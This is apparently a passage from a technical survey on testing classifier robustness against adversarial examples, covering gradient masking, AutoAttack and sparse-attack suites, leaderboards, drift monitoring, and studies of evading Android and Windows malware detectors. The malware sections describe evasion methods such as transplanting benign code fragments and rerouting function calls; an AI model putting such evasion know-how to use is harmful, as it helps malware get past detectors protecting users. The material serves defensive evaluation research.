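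If attacks with different loss functions give very different results, that is another clue that a test may overstate robustness. One training method in PRBench concentrates on the most damaging of many random perturbations. On the same CIFAR-10 task, a model trained this way kept 41.8% accuracy under ten steps of PGD and 33.5% under twenty, so accuracy was still falling when the attack stopped. A Carlini–Wagner attack reduced it to 0%. A developer who ran only PGD would have reported the model as fairly robust.

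Neither the presence nor the absence of these symptoms is conclusive. Zhong and Liu attribute much of the masking in sparse attacks to the L0 budget itself, because forcing a perturbation back to k pixels can undo what the gradient step achieved. In that case, the gap is partly due to the attack as well as the model. A model can also pass all of these checks and still have adversarial examples that no one has found.

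### Adapting the attack to the defence

An attack designed for ordinary models relies on assumptions that a defence may break, deliberately or not. In the best-known case, defensive distillation stopped existing attacks by making gradients vanish, but it failed as soon as Carlini and Wagner adapted their attack to it.

Other defences have also failed. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, describes how researchers broke seven defences from the ICLR 2018 conference after finding that the defences' gradients were misleading. In 2025, defences that clean images with diffusion models failed in the same way once testers computed the gradients correctly and sampled the randomness properly.

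To adapt an attack, a tester works out which part of the defence stops it and changes the attack to get around that part. The tester might use a differentiable approximation of a step that has no derivative, fool a detector as well as the classifier, or average the gradient over many runs of a randomised defence.

When a defence is random, whether an attack succeeds can depend on how many attempts the attacker gets, so the tester should state that number. Suppose a model classifies an altered image correctly 90% of the time. A single trial will probably show no error, but an attacker who submits the image ten times has a 65% chance of causing at least one.

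A model's developer is badly placed to test it alone, because they have an incentive to stop when their attacks fail. Publishing the code and weights lets other people attack the model too.

### Scoring several attacks together

Different attacks fail on different inputs, so testers usually run several. They should count an input as robust only if every attack on it fails.

Suppose two attacks each break 40% of all inputs. If they break the same inputs, together they break 40%, and robust accuracy is 60%. If they have no inputs in common, together they break 80%, and robust accuracy is 20%. In general, they break 80% minus the share that both break. Averaging the two robust accuracies gives 60% in every case, and so does reporting the stronger attack alone.

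Errors on unperturbed inputs narrow the range. If the model already gets 10% of the inputs wrong, those inputs count as successes for both attacks, so the overlap is at least 10% and the total is at most 70%.

In Zhong and Liu's traffic-sign tests, one model kept 88.4% accuracy under random search, 88.6% under the projected version of Sparse-PGD, and 96.2% under the unprojected version. Under all three attacks combined, its accuracy was 85.4%. Random search and projected Sparse-PGD were almost equally effective, but some of the images they broke were different.

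### AutoAttack

AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's standard test suite, combines four attacks with no settings to tune:

1. Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss is a strong general-purpose attack that adjusts its own step size.
2. Auto-PGD with the difference of logits ratio still works when a very confident model makes the cross-entropy gradient vanish.
3. The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack looks for the smallest change that alters the label. It approximates the nearby decision boundary as flat, steps to it and pulls the result back towards the original image. Multiplying the model's scores by a constant doesn't move the boundary, so this trick doesn't stop the attack.
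4. Square Attack changes randomly placed square blocks and keeps the changes that help. It uses no gradients, so it can expose models that have masked them.

AutoAttack runs each of its attacks only on the images where the earlier ones failed, so it needs more queries to test a more robust model. In tests by Scionis and colleagues, it took 195 queries per image on a model with no measured robustness under an L2 limit, and 7,566 on one that kept 77.1% accuracy.

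Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 published defences with AutoAttack. In all but one case, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, often by more than ten percentage points. AutoAttack is therefore a good minimum standard, but it is a fixed suite of attacks, so it can't adapt to an unusual defence. Talluri describes a later attack that addresses a problem in which one part of the loss has a much larger gradient than another and pushes the search in the wrong direction. This attack did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

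### Sparse-AutoAttack

Zhong and Liu built a similar suite for attacks that may change only a limited number of pixels. It runs unprojected Sparse-PGD, then projected Sparse-PGD, then the random search Sparse-RS, for 10,000 iterations each. They left out adaptive step sizes, momentum and the difference of logits ratio loss because none of these helped under an L0 limit. They also left out targeted attacks because one untargeted run with the same number of iterations worked better.

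With 20 changed pixels, the suite reduced the accuracy of CIFAR-10 models trained against L∞, L2 and L1 attacks to 6.7%, 4.9% and 16.9%, one to two points lower than the best single attack on each model. On the masked TRADES model, Sparse-RS alone reduced accuracy to 61.8%, and all three attacks together only reduced it to 61.7%. The model's true robust accuracy is probably lower, since Sparse-RS was still finding new adversarial examples after 10,000 iterations.

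The same model did much worse when the attacker could change one 5 by 5 block of pixels. This time the gradient attack was far stronger than random search, reducing accuracy to 26.7% rather than 56.4%. Gradients that are misleading under one kind of budget can therefore work well for an attacker under another, so a test for masking has to use the same budget as the developer's claim.

### Ensembles of smallest-perturbation attacks

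AutoAttack tests one budget at a time and doesn't show how much a longer search would find. In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues published an alternative based on seven attacks that look for the smallest successful change. These include σ-zero for L0 and a new version of Auto-PGD that shrinks its budget after a success and expands it after a failure. All seven could target particular wrong labels, and five could also run from several random starting points.

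For every image, the team kept the smallest successful change that any attack had found. These changes give the lowest accuracy curve the whole collection of attacks can produce, which the team calls the attack frontier. Running every attack takes too long for routine use, so they looked for a faster selection that comes close to this frontier.

The optimality index measures how close the curve from the selected attacks is to the frontier. It is the area between a horizontal line at the model's clean accuracy and the curve, divided by the area between the same line and the frontier. Both areas extend up to the budget where the frontier reaches zero. If the areas are 0.057 and 0.060, the index is 95%.

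Starting from an empty selection, an algorithm repeatedly adds the block of queries that raises the average index most per query, until it reaches the query limit. The team chose the attacks on 17 models and tested them on 13 others, with limits of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. Each larger selection contains the smaller ones, so a tester can continue an earlier run. Under L0, σ-zero received 8,500 of the 12,000 queries.

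On the 13 new models, raising the total from 4,000 to 12,000 queries increased the average index from 97.8% to 98.9% under L1, but only from 99.3% to 99.6% under L∞. These figures measure closeness to the smallest changes that the team's own collection found, and the distance to the true smallest changes is unknown.

The result of the comparison with AutoAttack depends on whether it covers the whole curve or only the standard budget. The table shows the number of models on which the 12,000-query selection was at least as strong as AutoAttack.

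| Limit | Whole curve | Standard budget | Average effect on accuracy at the standard budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower than AutoAttack |
| L2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| L∞ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

The new attacks are clearly better under L2. For one ImageNet model, they lowered the measured accuracy from AutoAttack's 20.3% to 15.5%, so AutoAttack had overstated it by at least 4.8 points. At the usual L∞ budget, AutoAttack was slightly stronger and used no more than 6,691 queries per image. But it needs a separate run for each budget, while one run of the ensemble gives the whole curve. The team drew AutoAttack's curves for the comparison by running it at ten budgets per model and joining the points with straight lines.

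The more serious weakness is that every attack in the collection uses gradients. Scionis and colleagues say the collection can't faithfully test models that mask their gradients, and their L0 ranking may include such a model. The top-ranked of 20 CIFAR-10 models was trained with Zhong and Liu's method and the TRADES loss, a combination that had appeared about 20 points more robust than it was until it was tested with Sparse-RS. Adding Sparse-RS to the collection would show whether the model's first place is justified.

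### What leaderboards compare

RobustBench ranks published models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, at one L∞ or L2 budget for each data set. Testing every model with the same attacks is a great improvement on letting each paper choose its own. But a high rank is weak evidence of robustness to sparse changes, patches or other budgets. In Scionis's rankings, which cover the whole curve, the best CIFAR-10 model under L∞ came 16th of 20 under L2, 14th under L1 and 13th under L0.

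MultiRobustBench, an earlier benchmark, tests 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. According to Talluri, each model did worse than random guessing against its most damaging attack, even where average results had improved.

Scionis and colleagues avoid choosing a single budget by comparing areas under curves of accuracy against budget. For each image, they find the model that needs the largest change before it fails, and these best cases form a "defence frontier". A model's score is the area under its own curve divided by the area under this frontier, so adding one strong model to the collection can lower the other models' scores. Both areas extend to the budget where the frontier reaches zero, so a model can raise its score by resisting changes that may be large enough to alter the true label.

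PRBench also publishes a combined score, which adds rescaled values for clean accuracy, both kinds of robustness, the gap between training and test results, and training time, all with equal weights. A developer who trains a model once and uses it for years has little reason to weight training time as heavily as robustness, so the separate columns are more useful than the total.

### Automated testing in 2026

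Auto-ART, an open-source tool that Talluri released in 2026, includes more than 50 attacks and 28 defences. Its main selling point is a quick check before the slow attacks begin. The check computes two numbers:

- The Robustness Diagnostic Index compares how far apart the classes are in the network's last hidden layer with how spread out each class is. If the average distance between class centres is 10 and the average distance of an image from its own centre is 3, the index is (10 − 3)/10 = 0.7.
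- The masking score is the average L2 length of the input gradient. The tool treats anything above 0.1 as a sign of masking, and can combine this with two further signs.

Talluri tested the index on ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench. By the scores in the paper, it ranked 42 of the 45 pairs in the same order as AutoAttack. That is impressive for a measure that runs no attack, but Talluri set the index's thresholds on the same ten models, and all ten were defended. An undefended network can also separate its classes well while having almost no robust accuracy, and the test doesn't show whether the index would detect that weakness.

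The evidence for the masking score is weaker. Talluri reports that it detects 92% of masked configurations, or 11 of 12, but he chose the threshold to reach that rate on those same 12 and gives no false alarm rate. The score also seems likely to miss the most familiar kind of masking, in which a model's outputs saturate and its gradients shrink towards zero, because small gradients produce a low score and no warning. The two models it flagged were the least robust of the ten, and models that are easy to fool tend to have large gradients anyway.

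Auto-ART's abstract also claims a gap of 23.5 percentage points between average and worst-case robustness. In the body of the paper, that gap is 11.2 points, and 23.5 is the drop from L∞ accuracy to accuracy under the worst norm. Even a 23.5-point drop looks small beside Scionis's results, where seven held-out CIFAR-10 models trained against L∞ attacks had 51.5% to 67.9% accuracy under L∞ and 4.4% to 15.0% under the standard L1 budget. Auto-ART's L1 test used smaller budgets and a single, older attack.

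The claimed speed is also hard to check. The paper reports that the index is about 30 times faster than AutoAttack, but gives AutoAttack's running time as 360 seconds in one place and 5,420 in another. The tool may still be a convenient way to run many attacks from one program, but there isn't enough evidence to trust its quick check as a replacement for any of them.

Automating adaptive attacks would be more valuable, since they take up the most of experts' time. Carlini and colleagues tested language-model agents on this in 2025. By Talluri's account, one agent broke 75% of defences rewritten as tidy exercises but only 13% of those in researchers' original code, while another broke 54% of the rewritten defences and 21% of the originals. Coding agents have improved a lot since then, so these rates are probably out of date.

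### What to demand from a robustness report

A reader should expect a report to include:

- the norm, the budget, the units and the valid range, with a reason for the budget;
- clean accuracy, the number of test inputs and the denominator of every percentage (with 1,000 images, an accuracy of 60% has a sampling error of about three points either way);
- each attack's loss, steps, restarts and queries, and the accuracy after doubling the effort;
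- at least one strong gradient-free attack, with its result shown separately;
- an attack adapted to the defence, preferably by someone who didn't design it;
- accuracy after every attack combined, input by input;
- accuracy at several budgets, including one large enough to bring it to zero;
- results under norms that the developer didn't train against;
- for a random defence, the number of draws and the rule for counting a success;
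- a clear label on each figure as an attack result, a certificate or a probability under noise;
- the code and weights, so that others can try to lower the number.

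## Tracking robustness over time

A robustness test covers one version of a model, one set of inputs and one set of attacks. After deployment, developers retrain the model, new data stop resembling the old, and attackers learn new methods. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) attacked Android malware detectors that nobody had retrained or hardened, and measured how the success rate changed as the malware became newer than the training data. Their attack disguised 70.0% of malware from the training years, 78.7% from the following year, 89.4% from two years later and 95.4% from three years later. They counted only malware that the detectors caught when it was unmodified, so ordinary misses don't explain the rise. The detectors were probably less sure of the newer samples, so smaller changes were enough to fool them.

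### Testing the model and watching its inputs

A developer can monitor robustness by repeating the attacks on each version of the model, which finds weaknesses that nobody has exploited yet. The developer can also watch incoming inputs for signs of an attack, but a month without any signs is little evidence of robustness, because there may have been no attacks.

USAD (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) is a detector that monitors a classifier's inputs. The operator keeps a reference set of clean inputs and collects incoming ones in small batches. For both sets, USAD takes the features from one of the classifier's last layers and measures how widely they spread and how they change when a little random noise is added to the input. Adversarial examples often lie near a decision boundary, so they tend to differ from clean inputs on both measures.

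USAD tests whether a difference is large by pooling the two sets, reshuffling them into new groups many times and recomputing the difference each time. If the operator sets the alarm at the 95th percentile of the reshuffled values, a window of clean inputs causes a false alarm about 5% of the time. A service that tests 1,000 windows a day would get about 50 false alarms, so it needs a higher percentile.

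Earlier detectors of this kind mostly compared average features and needed large windows. One caught 91% of attacked windows of 100 inputs but only 59% of those with 20. Zhou and colleagues report that USAD catches nearly all attacked windows of 10 inputs, at an L∞ limit of 4/255. But the alarm covers the whole window, so the operator still has to identify which inputs are adversarial. A harmless change in the data can also set it off, since the test only detects that the inputs differ from the reference set.

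Alarms that compare two time windows can also miss real changes. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2025) prove in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* that two adjacent one-week windows look the same when the data follow any pattern that repeats weekly.

### A monitoring procedure

A developer can repeat the following steps for every new version, and at regular intervals for a version that hasn't changed:

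1. Keep a fixed set of labelled test inputs, and collect a second set from recent data.
2. Run a fixed attack on both sets, with the same code, budget, steps and restarts each time.
3. Run a renewed attack, made up of the strongest methods now known and adapted to the current defence.
4. Whenever the renewed attack changes, run it on the previous version as well.
5. Compare the results with those of the previous version and of the first one, and raise an alarm if they cross a threshold chosen in advance.

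The fixed attack makes results comparable over time, and the renewed attack estimates the current risk. Suppose they give these robust accuracies:

| | Fixed attack | Renewed attack |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 55% | 45% |
| Version 2 | 54% | 44% |

A developer who tested version 1 with the fixed attack and version 2 with the renewed one would see measured robustness fall by 11 points and might blame the retraining. The retraining accounts for only one of those points, and the other ten reflect weaknesses that version 1 already had but the fixed attack did not reveal.

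Testers have to compute new perturbations for both attacks using each version's own weights. The earlier example of a retrained linear model showed that a new version can resist every stored adversarial example and still be just as easy to fool with new ones.

The alarm needs a limit on change and also a floor, which is the lowest robust accuracy the developer can accept given the harm a successful attack would do. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition with two limits on the model's loss. The looser limit applies for a set period after someone discovers a new attack, and the stricter one applies again when that period ends, which gives the developer a deadline for the repair.

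### Telling a real fall from noise

Suppose a model version classifies 500 of 1,000 inputs correctly under attack. The standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or 1.6 percentage points, so the 95% interval is about 50% ± 3 points. If the next version scores 48% on a different 1,000 inputs, the interval for the difference is wider, about ±4.4 points, because both scores are uncertain. The 2-point fall could easily be noise. Narrowing that interval to ±2 points would take about 4,800 inputs per version.

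Testing both versions on the same inputs usually helps much more, because only inputs whose outcome changes between versions affect the measured difference. If b of the n inputs were robust before but aren't now, and c changed the other way, robust accuracy has fallen by (b − c)/n, with a standard error of about √(b + c)/n. The table shows two ways robust accuracy can fall by 2 points on 1,000 inputs.

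| Robust before only (b) | Robust now only (c) | Fall | 95% interval for the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 2 points | 0.8 to 3.2 points |
| 200 | 180 | 2 points | −1.8 to 5.8 points |

The fall is very unlikely to be due to chance if 40 inputs switched, but it may well be if 380 did, even though the retraining has clearly changed which inputs are vulnerable. Some inputs also switch because the attack starts from random points, and running it twice on the same version shows how many.

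Repeated testing also causes false alarms. If each monthly test has a 5% chance of raising an alarm when nothing has changed, twelve independent tests have a 46% chance of raising at least one. Cutting the monthly chance to 1% reduces that to 11%. Alarms can also miss a slow decline. A model that loses one point a month might never trigger an alarm if it is compared only with the previous version, but it loses 12 points in a year, so step 5 also compares it with the first version.

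These intervals account only for chance variation in which inputs the developer tested, and the weakness of the attack may be a larger source of error.

### Which features a malware author can change

Malware detectors make a good test case because malware changes quickly and its writers try to evade detection. Many Android detectors represent a program as a long list of yes-or-no features, recorded as 1 or 0, such as whether it requests a certain permission or calls a certain function. Most attacks on these detectors only add features, changing 0s to 1s, because removing a feature may break the malicious behaviour.

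The additions also have to come from working code. Researchers usually cut self-contained fragments out of harmless apps and transplant them into the malware. Each fragment switches on a fixed group of features, so the attacker can't add only the feature with the most useful gradient. Suppose a linear detector scores malware higher than harmless apps, and a fragment adds three features with weights of −0.8, +0.3 and −0.1. The fragment lowers the score by 0.6. If the program already has the first feature, the same fragment raises the score by 0.2 and makes detection more likely.

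APG is a white-box attack that repeatedly adds the fragment that lowers the detector's score most. For a linear detector, the input gradient of the score is the detector's weights, so APG uses the weights to find that fragment.

### Thirty months of attacks

Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, attacked Android detectors every month from July 2022 to December 2024. The detectors were trained on apps from 2021 and then updated monthly with 400 newly labelled apps, usually those whose classifications were least certain. The data came from 224,965 apps in Google's app store. Of the distinct features in the test months, 85% had never appeared in the training year.

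Each month, the team attacked the malware that the current version detected, adding up to 100 fragments per app. They did not retrain on the attacked samples, so the test measured each deployed version on its own. They plotted the attack's success rate by month and took the area under the curve, scaled so that a constant rate of 50% gives an area of 50%. The table averages this area over every detector whose score can fall when someone adds a feature, including two designed to resist such additions.

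| Attack | How it chooses fragments | Success over time |
|---|---|---|
| Blind random | at random | 62.3% |
| Informed random | at random, from those that add a feature the detector reads | 82.8% |
| AdvDroidZero | by a search guided by the detector's score | 61.3% |
| EvadeDroid | at random, keeping those that lower the score | 89.5% |
| APG | by the largest drop in score, with full access | 96.4% |

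A budget of a hundred fragments is large, since even random additions succeeded more than half the time. The area also doesn't show whether the rate is rising or falling. Monthly rates of 10%, 50% and 90% give the same area as three months at 50%, but the first detector is failing while the second is stable, so an operator also needs the monthly values.

All five attacks had a 0% success rate throughout against monotone detectors, whose malware score can never fall when someone adds a feature. Herzog and colleagues built one, MalSets, which turns each feature into a list of non-negative numbers and keeps the largest value in each position across all the program's features. Adding a feature can't lower these maxima, and the final layer gives them only non-negative weights, so the score can't fall. This guarantee still holds after retraining if the developer keeps the same structure, but it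 doesn't cover attackers who remove malicious features or tamper with the training data.

Monotone detectors are less accurate because harmless features can't lower a program's malware score. MalSets had an F1 score of 38.4%, compared with 48.1% for the same design without the monotone constraint on the final layer. The drop was larger for older designs, with boosted decision trees scoring 23.9% with the constraint and 38.1% without it.

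The team also included attacked samples in the monthly retraining, which helped some detectors a great deal. APG's success rate against DRMD, a detector trained by reinforcement learning, fell from 100% to 26.0%, although the two figures average the months slightly differently. Its success rate against a simple linear detector stayed at 100%. The unconstrained version of MalSets fell to an F1 score of 36.7%, only 1.7 points below MalSets. This gap grew to 8.1 points when the attacker kept adding fragments until the detector was confident enough not to send the sample for labelling. An attacker who understands the update process can therefore keep useful examples out of retraining.

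### Gradient attacks on a detector that adapts every month

In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) studied AdvDA, a Windows malware detector that turns each program into an image and classifies it with a ResNet-18. Every month, AdvDA trains on labelled programs from an older period and 500 labelled programs from the current month. It also learns to produce features that don't reveal which period a program came from. The team tested each monthly version on the next month's malware, from August to December 2024. In those months, 35% to 50% of the malware families had not appeared in the previous month's data.

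They attacked the images with projected gradient descent (PGD) and the programs themselves with MalGuise. MalGuise reroutes function calls through added code that contains instructions with no effect, so the program still works. The only information MalGuise uses from the detector is its score.

Without a defence, PGD succeeded on every sample at an L∞ limit of 2/255. Adversarial training at the same limit cut the success rate to 3.2% when both the older and the newer programs were perturbed, and to 28.6% when only the newer ones were. The table shows the results at 8/255, averaged over five months and three false-alarm rate settings.

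| Trained on | PGD success at 8/255 | MalGuise success | Unmodified malware detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% |
| PGD at 2/255 | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% |
| PGD at 8/255 | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% |
| MalGuise, newer malware only | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% |
| MalGuise, older and newer malware | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% |

Protection at the small budget mostly disappeared at the larger one, so testing only at the training budget can miss a serious weakness. Training on one kind of attack also gave little or no protection against the other. PGD changes the whole image, and the result may not correspond to a working program, while MalGuise changes only small parts of the file. An operator who tracked only PGD would have seen its success rate fall from 100% to 12.1%, while MalGuise, which produces working malware, remained almost as successful as before.

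Li and colleagues compared all the models on the same samples, using only malware that every model detected before the attack. This makes the comparison fair, but it favours easily detected malware and leaves only 54 to 541 samples, depending on the month and the false-alarm setting. With 54 samples, a success rate of 12% has a 95% confidence interval of about ±9 percentage points, so small differences between single months could be due to chance.

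### Attackers with abilities missing from training

REPLICANT uses reinforcement learning to train a policy, a network that chooses which fragment to add next. The version for testing defences has full access to the detector and earns a reward whenever the malware score falls. McFadden and colleagues hardened seven types of detector over 15 rounds. In each round, they trained a new policy, collected the malware variants that evaded the detector, and retrained the detector on them.

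Against detectors hardened with examples from a policy that was still learning, a new policy evaded detection on 9.9% of samples and APG on 16.3%. Against detectors hardened with APG, those rates were 62.4% and 35.6%. The learning policy probably gave broader protection because it tried many different combinations, while APG picks the best fragment every time and so keeps producing similar examples.

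The team then hardened the detectors using only half the fragments and gave the attacker the rest in stages. The table shows REPLICANT's success rate.

| Fragments available to the attacker | Hardened with REPLICANT | Hardened with APG |
|---|---|---|
| The half used in training | 8.7% | 49.5% |
| All | 91.3% | 96.1% |

When training covered all the fragments, the same attack succeeded on only 9.9% of samples. The detectors could learn to resist the full set, but their resistance barely extended to fragments they hadn't seen. Doubling the attacker's abilities is a harsh test, and real attackers may gain new ones more slowly. Even so, a high score against last year's attack methods is weak evidence that a detector will resist current ones.

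Retraining on new data caused a different loss. The next table gives averages over three years. The team trained two attack policies at the start and left them unchanged. One has full access to the detector, and the other has access only to its labels.

| Detector | F1 score | Success with full access | Success with labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 26.7% | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| Updated monthly | 49.8% | 98.2% | 88.5% |
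| Hardened once | 29.5% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Hardened once, then updated monthly | 47.9% | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| Hardened once, then updated monthly with new attacks | 49.0% | 0.6% | 0.8% |

Ordinary monthly updates restored the hardened detectors' accuracy but eroded their robustness. Adding new adversarial examples to each update kept nearly all of both.

The last row probably understates the risk, because nobody trained a new policy against each updated detector. In the earlier test, a new policy evaded the hardened detectors on 9.9% of samples, compared with 0.1% for the unchanged policy here. The test periods differ, but the gap suggests the unchanged policy had become a weak test. This is the reason to recompute even a fixed attack on each version.

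### Updating a deployed model for new attacks

When monitoring reveals a new kind of attack, the developer can retrain from scratch on every known attack or fine-tune the deployed model. Dai and colleagues call the fine-tuning approach continual robust training. It starts with ordinary adversarial training on the attacks known at launch, then adds a short round whenever a new attack appears. Without further measures, the model loses some of its robustness to the old attacks.

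To limit forgetting, the team adds a penalty on how far an attack can move the model's raw scores, z, away from their values on the clean input:

λ · average of max_δ ‖z(x + δ) − z(x)‖₂,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. They prove that the gap between a model's losses under two attacks is at most a constant times the sum of these distances for the two attacks, plus a term for sampling error. If neither attack can move the scores far, the two losses must be close. Reducing the distance for one attack lowers the bound, but it doesn't guarantee that the distance for the other will fall.

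The team first trained CIFAR-10 models against L2 attacks with a limit of 0.5, then fine-tuned them only on StAdv, a spatial attack that shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their colours. The table gives accuracy under each attack.

| Model | L2 attack | Spatial attack |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on L2, no penalty | 69.7% | 2.1% |
| Then updated for the spatial attack, no penalty | 45.5% | 54.5% |
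| Trained on L2, with penalty | 69.8% | 48.2% |
| Then updated for the spatial attack, with penalty | 62.2% | 61.5% |

The penalty reduced the drop in L2 robustness from 24 points to 8. It also gave the first model considerable protection against the spatial attack before the update, when the developer wouldn't have known about that attack.

The team then added L∞ attacks and an attack that shifts colours. In the table below, "worst attack" means training the model on each image under the known attack that raises its loss most. The method with the penalty instead uses one known attack per batch, and more often picks attacks that the model resists poorly. In the combined column, an image counts only if the model withstands all four attacks on it.

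| Method | Average over four attacks | Combined | Total time | Last update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updates with penalty | 58.9% | 34.9% | 26.9 h | 3.4 h |
| Updates on the worst attack, no penalty | 57.7% | 36.0% | 26.8 h | 8.5 h |
| From scratch on the worst attack | 54.2% | 37.4% | 61.1 h | – |
| From scratch on random attacks | 54.3% | 30.8% | 13.2 h | – |

The main advantage of the penalty is a quick update. Updating a deployed model to handle the fourth attack takes about three and a half hours, compared with 61 hours for the most robust alternative, but combined robustness is 2.5 points lower. Training from scratch on random attacks takes less time in total but gives the weakest combined result. Not all of the CIFAR-10 findings hold on other datasets. Training from scratch beat fine-tuning on CIFAR-100 and on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

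### The duty under the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. It names adversarial examples among the threats that providers must address with technical measures where appropriate. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance for as long as it is in use. The Act does not set a minimum robust accuracy or specify which attacks to use in testing.

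These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law covers.
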